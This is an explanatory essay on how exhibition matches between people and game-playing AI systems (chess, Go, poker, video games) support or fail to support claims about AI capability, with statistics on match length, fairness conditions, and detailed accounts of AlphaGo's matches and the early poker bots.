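# What human-versus-AI exhibition matches showed about AI capability

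## How a match result becomes a claim about capability

An exhibition match is a publicised contest between an AI system and selected people, under conditions agreed for the occasion. The best-known early case is the 1997 chess match in which Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Between 2015 and 2019, AI systems beat leading professionals at the board game Go, at poker, and at two video games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Some of these systems, or their successors, later lost to amateurs or members of the public who had found a weakness. Journalists and researchers have treated such results as measurements of how capable AI has become. Whether a match can measure this depends on its details, which people tend to leave out when they retell the result.

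In September 2026, PC Gamer ran the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The grandmaster was Shin Jinseo of South Korea, and the engine was KataGo, a leading Go program. The headline doesn't mention that Shin started with two extra stones on the board, a handicap given to the weaker side. The Chinese headline from 观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), begins with the two stones, and the article adds that the sides did not play on equal terms. Both headlines are true, but a reader of the English one could easily conclude that a person can now beat a top Go program in an even game, which the match did not test.

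### What fixes the meaning of a result

Four facts fix what a match result means: the exact system, the version of the game, the opponents and the playing conditions.

One system name can cover several versions of different strength. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, played over a hundred games against some of the world's best players in 1991 and 1992. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) recount in *Leveling the Playing Field* that Tesauro used three versions in these games. Only the last was nearly a match for the former world champion Bill Robertie, who finished one point ahead after 40 games. The combined record of all the games therefore doesn't measure the strength of any one version.

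The version of the game matters because organisers often impose a restriction, a rule that removes part of the normal game so the system doesn't have to handle it. In Dota 2, they can remove most of the playable characters. Canaan and colleagues borrow a useful test from Peter Stone and others, who were writing rules for football between robots and people. The rules should preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots won, most people would agree they had won at football rather than at a similar game.

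Publicity for a match usually names the opponents without describing how well they could prepare. Kasparov argued that IBM should have released Deep Blue's earlier games before the match. IBM's team had concentrated its opening preparation on the lines it expected from Kasparov, but none of the work aimed specifically at him came up in play.

A match result also depends on the playing conditions, such as the time limits, the number of games, and how each side sees and acts. In video games, one side can have an interface advantage, which is a benefit that comes from how it sees or acts in the game rather than from its decisions. For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 program received as data the remaining health of every unit in its sight, which a person has to check by clicking on the units one by one.

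*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that a result on a benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare AI models, rarely leads to a consequential claim in one step. The system, the population, the outcome or the conditions may change between steps. An argument from a match can go wrong when any of these same four facts changes.

### The claims a win might support

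A capability claim is a general statement about what a system can do, inferred from particular results. A win by itself shows only that the system beat these particular people at this version of the game, under these conditions. An accurate record of the match is enough to establish that.

The typical-case claim is that a system usually beats the opponents it meets. Supporting it requires many games by a single unchanged version against opponents who represent the relevant group, such as professionals or anyone with an internet connection. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on diagnosing weaknesses in AI models, defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across many similar conditions. By that definition, one failed test item isn't enough to diagnose a weakness because the failure may be an accident, and the same caution applies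 to a single win.

To support the claim that a system beats the best people, it should be tested against several top players. A champion is one player with one style, who may be tired or nervous on the day, and the next player in the rankings may pose quite different problems. The players should also have good reason to try hard and time to study the system beforehand. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that claims about an algorithm's success are more accurate when they rest on a rigorous comparison with people on the same task.

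The full-task claim is that a system has mastered the whole activity, not only the version it played. Supporting this claim also requires results from games played without the restrictions. A win under restrictions doesn't show how the system would handle what was left out, which might be trivial for it or the hardest part of the game.

The worst-case claim is that no opponent, however well prepared, can reliably beat the system. More ordinary wins can't establish this, because the claim covers every possible opponent, including those who haven't played yet. The evidence has to come from people or programs that look for ways to beat the system and have many attempts. In some games, researchers can also calculate or bound a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. The worst-case claim can be false even when the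 typical-case claim is true. When OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 program for four days in 2019, the program won 99.4% of its competitive games, but Canaan and colleagues note that one team beat it ten times in a row.

Finally, only performance on other tasks is good evidence that a skill transfers to them, though people often take a win as a sign that it does. The inference is fairly safe with a human champion, because somebody who plays Go better than anyone else can surely manage on a board of another size, and could lose on purpose if asked. But Gary Marcus, a critic of such inferences whom Canaan and colleagues cite, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, could not generalise to variations of Go without further training.

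These claims can't quite be ranked from easiest to hardest, because a system could be unbeatable at a restricted game and hopeless at the full one, or decent at many games and the best at none. But a rule from *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper that applies the theory of test validity to machine learning, still holds: the wider the conclusion one draws from a score, the more intermediate steps it rests on, and each step needs its own evidence.

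### Self-play, search and Elo ratings

Many of the systems in these matches learned through self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. TD-Gammon already learned this way. Its neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, predicted the result of a game from a given position. As the program played each game against itself, the training procedure adjusted the numbers to shrink the gap between the predictions and what happened. Self-play provides unlimited practice, but only against one sort of opponent. The AI researcher Mike Cook warned in 2018 that OpenAI's Dota 2 program might fail in situations it had never encountered in self-play, such as unusual line-ups of characters.

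During a game, a program uses search to choose its moves. It tries possible moves from the current position, then the replies, then the replies to those, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards to the move with the best prospects. A Go program cannot try every sequence, because a player has roughly 300 options per turn and a game lasts about 200 moves, so AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which sequences to explore. Search effort in Go is usually measured in visits, the number of positions a program examines before choosing a move. The same network generally plays better with more visits, so readers cannot fully identify the system from a match report that omits the search settings.

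An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player rated d points above the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points give 0.76, and 400 points give 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Players gain rating points when they score better than expected and lose them when they score worse.

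The rating formula assumes that one number per player is enough to predict results. If A is rated well above B, and B well above C, then A must be an overwhelming favourite against C. An exploit breaks that assumption because it lets a player win by triggering a particular flaw in the opponent rather than by playing better in general. With an exploit, C might beat A despite losing to nearly everybody else. A high rating is therefore decent evidence of typical performance within the pool of players who produced it, but weak evidence of worst-case performance.

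### How little a short match proves

Suppose a system wins both games of a two-game match. How low could its true win rate be?

If the true chance of winning a single game is p, and we assume for now that the games are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chances in the next, then the chance of winning both is p². If p were 0.5, two wins would happen a quarter of the time, so the result hardly rules out an even contest. The usual convention is to reject a value of p only if it would produce a result at least this good less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where p² = 0.05, so after two wins out of two, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true win rate is about 0.22, or 22%.

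If the system lost a game, the sum must include the probabilities of all results at least as good as the one observed. For four wins in five games, the bound is the solution to 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.05, which is about 0.34. The last column of the table gives each bound as an Elo difference, using the formula above.

| Result | Games won | Lower bound on true win rate | Elo difference at the bound |
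|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wins in 2 | 100% | 22% | −216 |
| 4 wins in 5 | 80% | 34% | −113 |
| 10 wins in 10 | 100% | 74% | +183 |
| 14 wins in 15 | 93% | 72% | +165 |

Even a lopsided 4–1 victory does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the winner is the weaker player. If the players were evenly matched, a given player would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time. It takes at least five straight wins to put the lower confidence bound on the winner's chance of winning a game above one half. Raising that bound to 95% takes 59 straight wins, and raising it to 99% takes 299.

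The 22% bound is the lowest win rate that a 2–0 result does not rule out, and the best single estimate from the games alone is much higher. Developers also tend to have other evidence, such as thousands of test games against other programs. But the claim about capability then rests mostly on that evidence, which deserves as much scrutiny as the televised games get.

The table also overstates how much a match can show, because players learn during a real match and its games are therefore not independent. A commentator quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, the company's account of its 2016 match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, thought that Lee had arguably spent the first two games looking for a weakness, in a style unlike his own. If so, those games are weaker evidence than they seem of how Lee's normal play would have fared. Once a player finds a weakness, a program that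 stays the same between games will still have it. The program's chance of winning can then drop sharply from one game to the next, so there is no single p to estimate.

Developers also change their systems between games. Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to a new version 3½–2½ a year later. He leads 6½–5½ over the twelve games combined, but that score doesn't show how he compared with either version. DeepMind, the Google company behind AlphaGo, changed its StarCraft II program AlphaStar after it won a set of private games. The new version had to move its view around the map much as a person does, and it lost a public game. The new interface, the opponent's experience or chance may explain the loss, and one game isn't enough to tell which.

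Even a thousand games against the same opponent would establish only the win rate against that opponent.

### Performance, competence and fair conditions

More games make the win rate more certain but don't explain where the wins come from. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics to that question in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support, as though surprised. They have the competence, but their poor motor control hides it.

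The two can come apart in either direction. A machine may match people for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question, or it may fail because of some superficial limit on how it receives the task or gives its answer. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons "species-fair", each with an example from image recognition:

- Limit machines like humans. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of image classifiers and then altered pictures to fool them. The altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly.
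- Limit humans like machines. Zhou and Firestone asked people to label apparently meaningless patterns from the machine's own fixed vocabulary, and people agreed with the machine's odd answers more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each side. Researchers had concluded that people recognise objects from discrete fragments and machines do not, but they had selected the fragments for people. With fragments selected for machines, Funke and colleagues found the same pattern in both.

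Firestone mainly worries that observers read too much into machine failures. With exhibition matches, the risk is mostly that they read too much into a win, but the same remedy applies. Firestone mentions that game-playing machines often have a constant view of the whole map, machine-level calculation speed and superhuman response times. A program with those abilities may win without choosing better plans than its opponent. Testing this requires removing those abilities and running the match again, which is roughly what DeepMind did with AlphaStar's view of the map.

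Canaan and colleagues offer a fuller checklist of what might differ between the sides. They list seven dimensions of fairness:

- Input: do both sides receive the same information in the same form?
- Output: can they take the same actions, with the same speed and precision?
- Experience: have they spent the same amount of time playing?
- Knowledge: can they draw on the same material compiled by others, such as tables of openings?
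- Compute: do they have the same computational power, however one measures that for a brain?
- Psychology: are both open to fear, joy and mental fatigue?
- Common sense: do both know the everyday facts that a game takes for granted, for example that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth having?

Contests between people normally regulate only input and output, through weight classes or bans on certain drugs, and treat everything else as skill. People don't think it unfair that one grandmaster has studied more than another, but they do object when a machine has a database. Input and output matter much less in board games than in video games. AlphaGo needed a person to enter the moves and place its stones, but a camera and a robotic arm would not have made it a better Go player.

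Canaan and colleagues follow the list to its limit and conclude that a completely fair contest is possible only against an opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, and that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. The second conclusion seems right. The first matters less than it might appear, because most capability claims do not require complete fairness. A typical-case claim concerns the system as its developers built it, including its fast reactions, which may be what a user wants outside games. A claim that a program out-thinks professionals, however, does require the two sides to have nearly equal input and output. For a claim that a machine could replace people at a task, the relevant dimension is compute, since a system that costs several times as much as the person it beats is not a practical replacement.

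## AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. Under Chinese rules, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround. White gets extra points, called komi, because Black has the advantage of moving first. Professionals hold ranks from 1 dan to 9 dan. Before AlphaGo, programs had beaten 9-dan professionals only with a handicap of four or five stones.

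### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search. A policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict strong amateurs' moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions held back for testing. A value network, trained on self-play games, estimated who would win from a given position. A third, much cruder component could perform rollouts, playing a position out to the end almost instantly.

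On each turn the search repeated four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position until the line leaves the part of the tree already explored.
2. Add the new position and get move probabilities for it from the policy network.
3. Score the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.
4. Pass the score back up the line, updating the average for every move along it.

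When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. "Most promising" in the first step meant the highest sum of two numbers. One was the move's average score so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The other was a bonus for moves the search had neglected:

bonus = c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. Suppose a position has had 10,000 visits. A move with a P of 10% and 999 visits gets a bonus of 0.05. A move with a P of 0.01% gets the same bonus before the search has tried it. The search could therefore spend a very long time on a position without trying a move with a very low P.

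DeepMind had also used self-play to train a stronger policy network, which won more than 80% of its games against the first. But the full program played better when its search used the first network, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. So AlphaGo's search mainly explored moves that a strong amateur would have considered.

### Four events and three programs

The version names in this table come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 DeepMind paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Once a player's main time runs out, they must make each move within an overtime period or lose that period.

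| Event | Version and hardware | Time for each player | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, October 2015, formal games | AlphaGo Fan, 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 1 hour, then three 30-second periods | 5–0 |
| Fan Hui, October 2015, informal games | AlphaGo Fan, 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | Three 30-second periods only | 3–2 |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee, 48 TPUs | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | 4–1 |
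| Online games, December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master, 4 TPUs | At most 1 minute, then three periods, nearly all of 20 or 30 seconds | 60–0 |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | AlphaGo Master, 4 TPUs | 3 hours, then five 60-second periods | 3–0 |

### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the last three European championships. He played one formal and one informal game against AlphaGo on each of five consecutive days at DeepMind's London office. Fan chose the time limits in advance, an impartial referee supervised, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. DeepMind kept the result secret until the paper came out in January 2016.

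AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan, which is the score people remember. Fan won two of the five faster informal games, on the first and last days, so AlphaGo's record over all ten games was 8–2. The shorter time limit may have weakened the program's play more than Fan's, or he may just have had two good games, but five games at each speed are too few to tell.

The 2016 paper also described AlphaGo as playing "at the level of the strongest human players", which the match did not show. Fan was far below that level, ranked 633rd in the world according to a report the following March. AlphaGo's Elo rating of 3,140 was only 232 points above his, which implies an expected score of 0.79 against him. Even that gap was not independent evidence, because DeepMind calculated the ratings by adding Fan's ten games to a tournament among programs. The gap therefore mostly reflects AlphaGo's 8–2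 score in those games.

The single-machine version had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. This was strong evidence that it was better than those programs, but little evidence of how it would do against a top professional. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy. He said the real achievement would be to play one of the very best players, and he expected Lee Sedol to beat it.

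### Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee was the right opponent for that test because he held the top rank of 9 dan and had won 18 international titles. He predicted that he would win by a landslide. AlphaGo had also changed since October. Its networks were larger, and its value network was now trained on fast games played by the full program, including search. The earlier value network had been trained on games between copies of the policy network alone. Lee could therefore study only games played by a weaker version of AlphaGo.

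The five games took place in Seoul under Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5 points and no handicap. Lee resigned the first three. In the second, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professional commentators, most of whom would not have considered it. Some observers had wondered whether AlphaGo could handle ko fights, in which players repeatedly recapture the same point, but it handled them well in the third game.

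Lee played White in game 4, and the first eleven moves repeated game 2. He then took secure territory along the edges and in the corners, and let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence at the top and in the centre, which he began to invade at move 40. AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere to gain the initiative, and it made no mistake when Lee probed its position between moves 72 and 76. By then commentators thought Lee was close to losing.

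At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre. Gu Li, a former world champion, called it a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Lee followed up strongly at move 82. AlphaGo's estimate only collapsed around move 87, and it played a run of very bad moves from then until move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo defended well later but never recovered, and it resigned after move 180, when its estimate had fallen below its 20% resignation threshold.

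Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave the same account, saying that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 but its evaluation did not reflect it until around move 87. For about eight moves, AlphaGo's estimate was badly wrong in the fight that decided the game, so a system's own confidence may not give timely warning of its errors.

Hassabis's account doesn't explain why AlphaGo missed the danger. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of this kind of search, which saves computation by neglecting lines that look irrelevant and occasionally misses a decisive one. The bonus formula shows how that could happen, though Ormerod was writing before any detailed analysis of those moves existed. He also recognised the bad moves after move 87 as typical of such programs. AlphaGo probably played them because it maximised its chance of winning,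 regardless of the margin. Once every move seems to lose, that goal gives little basis for choosing a solid move over one that works only if the opponent blunders.

Game 5 was closer than the final score suggests. Lee asked to play Black because he thought AlphaGo was stronger as White and he wanted to win the harder way. Hassabis agreed. Early in the game, AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake". The commentator Michael Redmond guessed that it had missed a capturing trick that people learn to recognise as a pattern but that takes a long calculation to find from scratch. AlphaGo caught up and won.

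AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee is good evidence that this version could beat one of the world's best players over a match. It is weaker evidence that AlphaGo was clearly better than Lee, because chance can greatly affect the result of five games and the program made serious errors in two of them.

**Changes after the match.** The next version, Master, used a single network with a newer design to suggest moves and predict the winner. During training, the program now searched each self-play position, and the network learned to match the search's move preferences as well as to predict the winner. If the search finds that a move the network rated unlikely is strong, this training raises the move's probability, and later searches consider it sooner. That should reduce blind spots of the kind Ormerod suspected. But Silver and colleagues present the method as a general improvement without linking it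 to game 4, and they report no test of whether Master would have answered move 78 correctly.

### Master and Ke Jie, 2016 to 2017

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem, first as "Magister" and then as "Master". It moved to a second server, FoxGo, after 30 games. It played about ten games a day with hardly any rest, so many people soon suspected it was a program. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. It won 60 games in a row, and DeepMind then confirmed that Master was AlphaGo.

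The 60 games involved 44 professionals, including most of the world's best. Ke Jie, then the world number one, lost three times. Park Junghwan of South Korea lost five times, and Shin Jinseo, then a 6-dan player, lost once. These games are much better evidence of AlphaGo's typical performance than the match in Seoul. Sixty wins in a row put the lower bound on its true win rate at about 95%, assuming the games were independent.

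However, these games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, and professionals play worse at that speed. Some of Master's opponents may also have treated an anonymous online game as a chance to experiment. The operator twice entered a different move from the one AlphaGo had chosen.

The match against Ke in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 addressed the question of speed by giving each side three hours, more than in Seoul. The winner's prize was $1.5 million. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point and the other two by resignation. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, so it may have been safely ahead in the first game, and the half-point margin doesn't show that Ke came close. Three wins alone would rule out only a true win rate below 37% for AlphaGo, but together with the online games they make it hard to believe that Ke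 was Master's equal.

During the same event, five world champions played one game against AlphaGo as a team, with two and a half hours on the clock. They discussed each move, and they too resigned. The game was a useful extra test because teammates can catch each other's oversights.

### Few restrictions, but few chances to find a weakness

AlphaGo's matches had fewer restrictions than any others of the period. The games used a full-size board and the normal rules, with no handicap, and the time limits against Lee and Ke suited serious professional play. The opponents were as strong as anyone could find. Go made it easier to play with few restrictions because its rules are short, both players can see the whole board, and they move in turn.

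The full-task claim therefore holds up well for the standard game, but it doesn't cover every variant that people play. Silver and colleagues had trained the value network only for a komi of 7.5 points, so when they tested AlphaGo in handicap games against other programs, they had to keep that komi and use non-standard handicap rules.

AlphaGo won 12 of its 13 formal games against Fan, Lee and Ke, but that record combines the results of three versions, one for each opponent. Lee had no practice games against the version he faced. Ke could study the 60 online games, three of which he had played himself, but he could not practice the same opening repeatedly against Master, the version he faced, to find mistakes in its replies.

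After AlphaGo beat Ke, DeepMind retired it from play and moved the team to other problems. The company published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and in December 2017 it released a teaching tool with estimates of the chance of winning from some 6,000 openings, calculated by the Master version of AlphaGo. Both were useful to students of Go, but neither let anyone outside DeepMind play against the program.

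### "Superhuman at Go" in 2017

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history". Most of the evidence came from long matches against its predecessors, under the same time limits and rules as in Seoul. A version trained for three days won 100 games to 0 against the exact program that had beaten Lee, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

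These results support the typical-case claim in a way no human match could, because people can't play a hundred two-hour games in a row. They also show that much stronger play than the 2016 program's was possible. In a separate tournament with five seconds a move, the larger version of Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. The gap between Zero and Master corresponds to an expected score of about 87% for Zero, close to the 89% it scored in the long games.

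The numbers are less informative about play against people, because Zero's opponents in these tests were all programs, and its closest rivals were earlier AlphaGos built by the same team along similar lines. Silver and colleagues warn that ratings from self-play alone are "unrealistically high", and they added the games against Fan and Lee to connect the scale to human players. Those two matches total ten games. DeepMind also said Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, but then cautioned that this advantage did not carry over to top human players.

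There is still a strong case that AlphaGo was superhuman in 2017, if "superhuman" means that it would usually beat the best human players in an ordinary game. Master won 60 fast games against top professionals and three slow games against Ke, who had three hours to think in each, and Zero usually beat Master. Anyone who doubted the claim would have had to suppose that every leading professional, including Ke, had underperformed.

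The matches did not show that AlphaGo could beat every possible opponent. Lee came close to making that claim about AI when he retired in 2019 and called it "an entity that cannot be defeated", although he had won a game against AlphaGo. Zero's 100 wins over an older AlphaGo don't establish the claim either, because that opponent was not looking for a flaw in Zero. Great overall strength also doesn't guarantee every elementary skill. Zero learned to read ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late in its training, after much subtler ideas. AlphaGo never faced determined opponents who could play unlimited games against a fixed version, but later Go programs did, and amateurs learned to beat one of the strongest.

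## Poker matches and the number of hands a win needs

Go involves no chance apart from the players' own choices, so even five games are some evidence of who is stronger. Poker also depends on the luck of the deal, so a good player can easily lose to a weaker one over thousands of hands. Judging capability from a poker match therefore requires separating skill from luck.

### The game and its luck

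The matches of 2015 to 2017 used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player version of the most popular form of poker. One player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, and the other with a small blind half that size. Each player gets two private cards. They bet, then bet again after three public cards are dealt, after a fourth and after a fifth. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. "No-limit" means that a raise can be any size up to all the player's chips. If neither player folds, the one with the best five-card hand from the private and public cards wins the pot.

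Researchers measure results in mbb/hand, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750, because they lose a whole big blind on one hand and half of one on the next.

Margins of that size are tiny next to the swings in a single hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, ran a million hands between two copies of a program, each starting every hand with 100 big blinds. The standard deviation of the result, the usual measure of spread, was about 13 big blinds per hand, or 13,000 mbb. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands:

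standard error = standard deviation / √(number of hands)

After 3,000 hands the standard error is about 237 mbb/hand, nearly five times a good professional's edge. By the usual 95% convention, a result is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An edge of 50 mbb/hand needs about 260,000 hands to reach that threshold. The matches below used stacks of 200 big blinds, which make the swings larger. The uncorrected results of the DeepStack match imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds, which would raise the requirement to about 870,000 hands.

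### Dealing the same cards twice

Since no professional will play 870,000 hands against a program, organisers have to remove some of the luck. One way, also used in tournament bridge, is to deal each hand twice. Two people play as a pair in separate rooms, and the program plays the second person with the same cards the first person held against it.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which a person with two aces wins $5,000 from the program's two kings. In the other room, the program has the aces and wins $10,000 from the partner's kings. The two people lose $5,000 overall because the program won more with the same cards, even though the first person's win looks like good play on its own.

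In 2007, Ali Eslami and Phil Laak played the University of Alberta's program Polaris at limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes. The university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* lists a $2,275 loss for Eslami and a $2,670 win for Laak over four sessions. Together they finished $395 ahead, but the university found no statistically significant difference in skill between the sides.

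Mirrored hands still leave plenty of luck in the result. If one partner raises where the other calls, the same cards produce pots of very different sizes. A program that bluffs at random may also bluff in one room and not in the other.

### The AIVAT correction

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, goes further by estimating how lucky each event was and subtracting that luck from the score. Suppose the dealer is about to turn over the last card, and one card in four is good for the program. The program's estimated winnings from the hand are +100 chips after a good card and −20 after a bad one. Before the card appears, the estimate is therefore ¼ × 100 + ¾ × (−20) = +10. AIVAT adds a correction to the actual result:

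correction = estimate before the event − estimate after the event

After a good card the correction is 10 − 100 = −90, so if the program then wins 130 chips, its corrected score is 40. After a bad card the correction is 10 + 20 = +30, so if the program then loses 30 chips, its corrected score is zero.

Over many hands these corrections average ¼ × (−90) + ¾ × 30 = 0, so they don't favour either side. This holds even when the estimates are wrong. If the program had put the value of a good card at 60 instead of 100, the estimate beforehand would be zero and the corrections would be −60 and +20, which also average zero. Poor estimates leave more luck in the score but don't bias it. Burch and colleagues prove this for the whole method, so no player can improve their expected score by adapting their style to the correction.

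AIVAT treats the program's random choices in the same way. If a program bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time, its developers know that figure and can correct for the bluff as if it were a dealt card. They can't do this for a person's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities. The opponent never sees the program's private cards during the betting, so given the same bets, they would have acted the same way whichever cards the program held. AIVAT can therefore also average the result over all those possible cards, weighted by how likely the program was to bet that way with each.

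In the million-hand experiment, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 68%, to roughly 4 big blinds. About a tenth as many hands are then enough for the same certainty, because the number needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. AIVAT removes more luck when its estimates are better, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that it was even more effective with DeepStack's estimates.

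### Four matches

Carnegie Mellon University developed Claudico and Libratus, and later developed Pluribus with Facebook. Researchers in Canada and the Czech Republic developed DeepStack. In this table, the standard errors for Claudico and Libratus were calculated from a published significance threshold, and those for DeepStack and Pluribus include the AIVAT correction.

| Program | Opponents | Prize money | Hands | Program's result (mbb/hand) | Standard error |
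|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four leading heads-up specialists | $100,000 | 80,000 | −92 | about 48 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals from 17 countries | C$8,750 | 44,852 | +486 | 20 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four leading heads-up specialists | $200,000 | 120,000 | +147 | about 39 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | $50,000 | 10,000 | +48 | 25 |

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

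Claudico played at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015 against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Polk had published a ranking of heads-up no-limit players with himself first, Kim second, Li third and Les apparently in the top ten. According to Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, each professional was guaranteed $10,000, and the other $60,000 went to the top three in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. Each player therefore had a reason to keep trying however the team was doing.

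The professionals each played 20,000 hands, in mirrored pairs, and finished 732,713 chips ahead in total. The big blind was 100 chips, so they won about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand (92 mbb/hand), nearly twice the margin that professionals call sizable.

The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), nevertheless called the result a "statistical tie". Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* reported a win for the professionals and kept the university's phrase in quotation marks. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported a "statistical draw". According to Ganzfried, the margin was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

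The professionals won the earlier 80,000-hand match by 92 mbb/hand, narrowly missing statistical significance. Brown said that in the later match, Libratus needed to win by 77 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands for a significant result. The format was similar, so the threshold for 80,000 hands should have been about 77 × √(120,000 / 80,000) = 94 mbb/hand.

"Tie" is a poor word for this result, because failing to rule out equality is different from finding it. The 95% range for Claudico's true result runs from a win of about 3 mbb/hand to a loss of 186, so most of the range is losses. Sandholm was more careful in a later interview for *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros*, where he repeated the phrase but added, "Certainly the AI was not better."

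The match also exposed a flaw in how Claudico handled bet sizes. Its developers had solved a simplified version of the game that allowed only certain bet sizes, and the program rounded an opponent's bet to one of them. In one hand Claudico had put in nearly half of its 20,000 chips, but after rounding it acted as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded, although it needed only a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about a 33% chance against the opponent's actual cards. Such mistakes were rare, but Ganzfried warns that they add up against opponents who know about them and choose bet sizes that cause them. After talking to Polk, he concluded that Polk saw this flaw as Claudico's biggest weakness.

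Partway through the match, Claudico's developers removed its largest bets in the final round of betting because they worried that it was making very large bluffs with the wrong cards. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the professionals' own analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets.

### DeepStack and the quality of the opposition

DeepStack avoided most of the rounding problem by recalculating its strategy at every decision, using the actual pot size. A neural network estimated what each possible hand would be worth a few bets later, so the program didn't have to calculate to the end of the game.

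The 33 opponents played online in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them, and all had described themselves as professionals when they registered. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, at up to four tables at once. Only the top three finishers won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 of the 33 played all 3,000 hands.

DeepStack's win rate was 492 ± 220 mbb/hand when measured by chips won and 486 ± 40 when corrected with AIVAT (95% confidence intervals). AIVAT barely changed the average, but it reduced the uncertainty as much as playing thirty times as many hands would have.

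The correction made more difference to individual results. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb/hand from DeepStack in chips, but after the correction his result was a loss of 70 ± 119, the best of any player who finished. Kaishi Sun lost 5 mbb/hand in chips and 363 ± 116 after the correction. DeepStack's corrected lead was significant against every finisher except Sturc.

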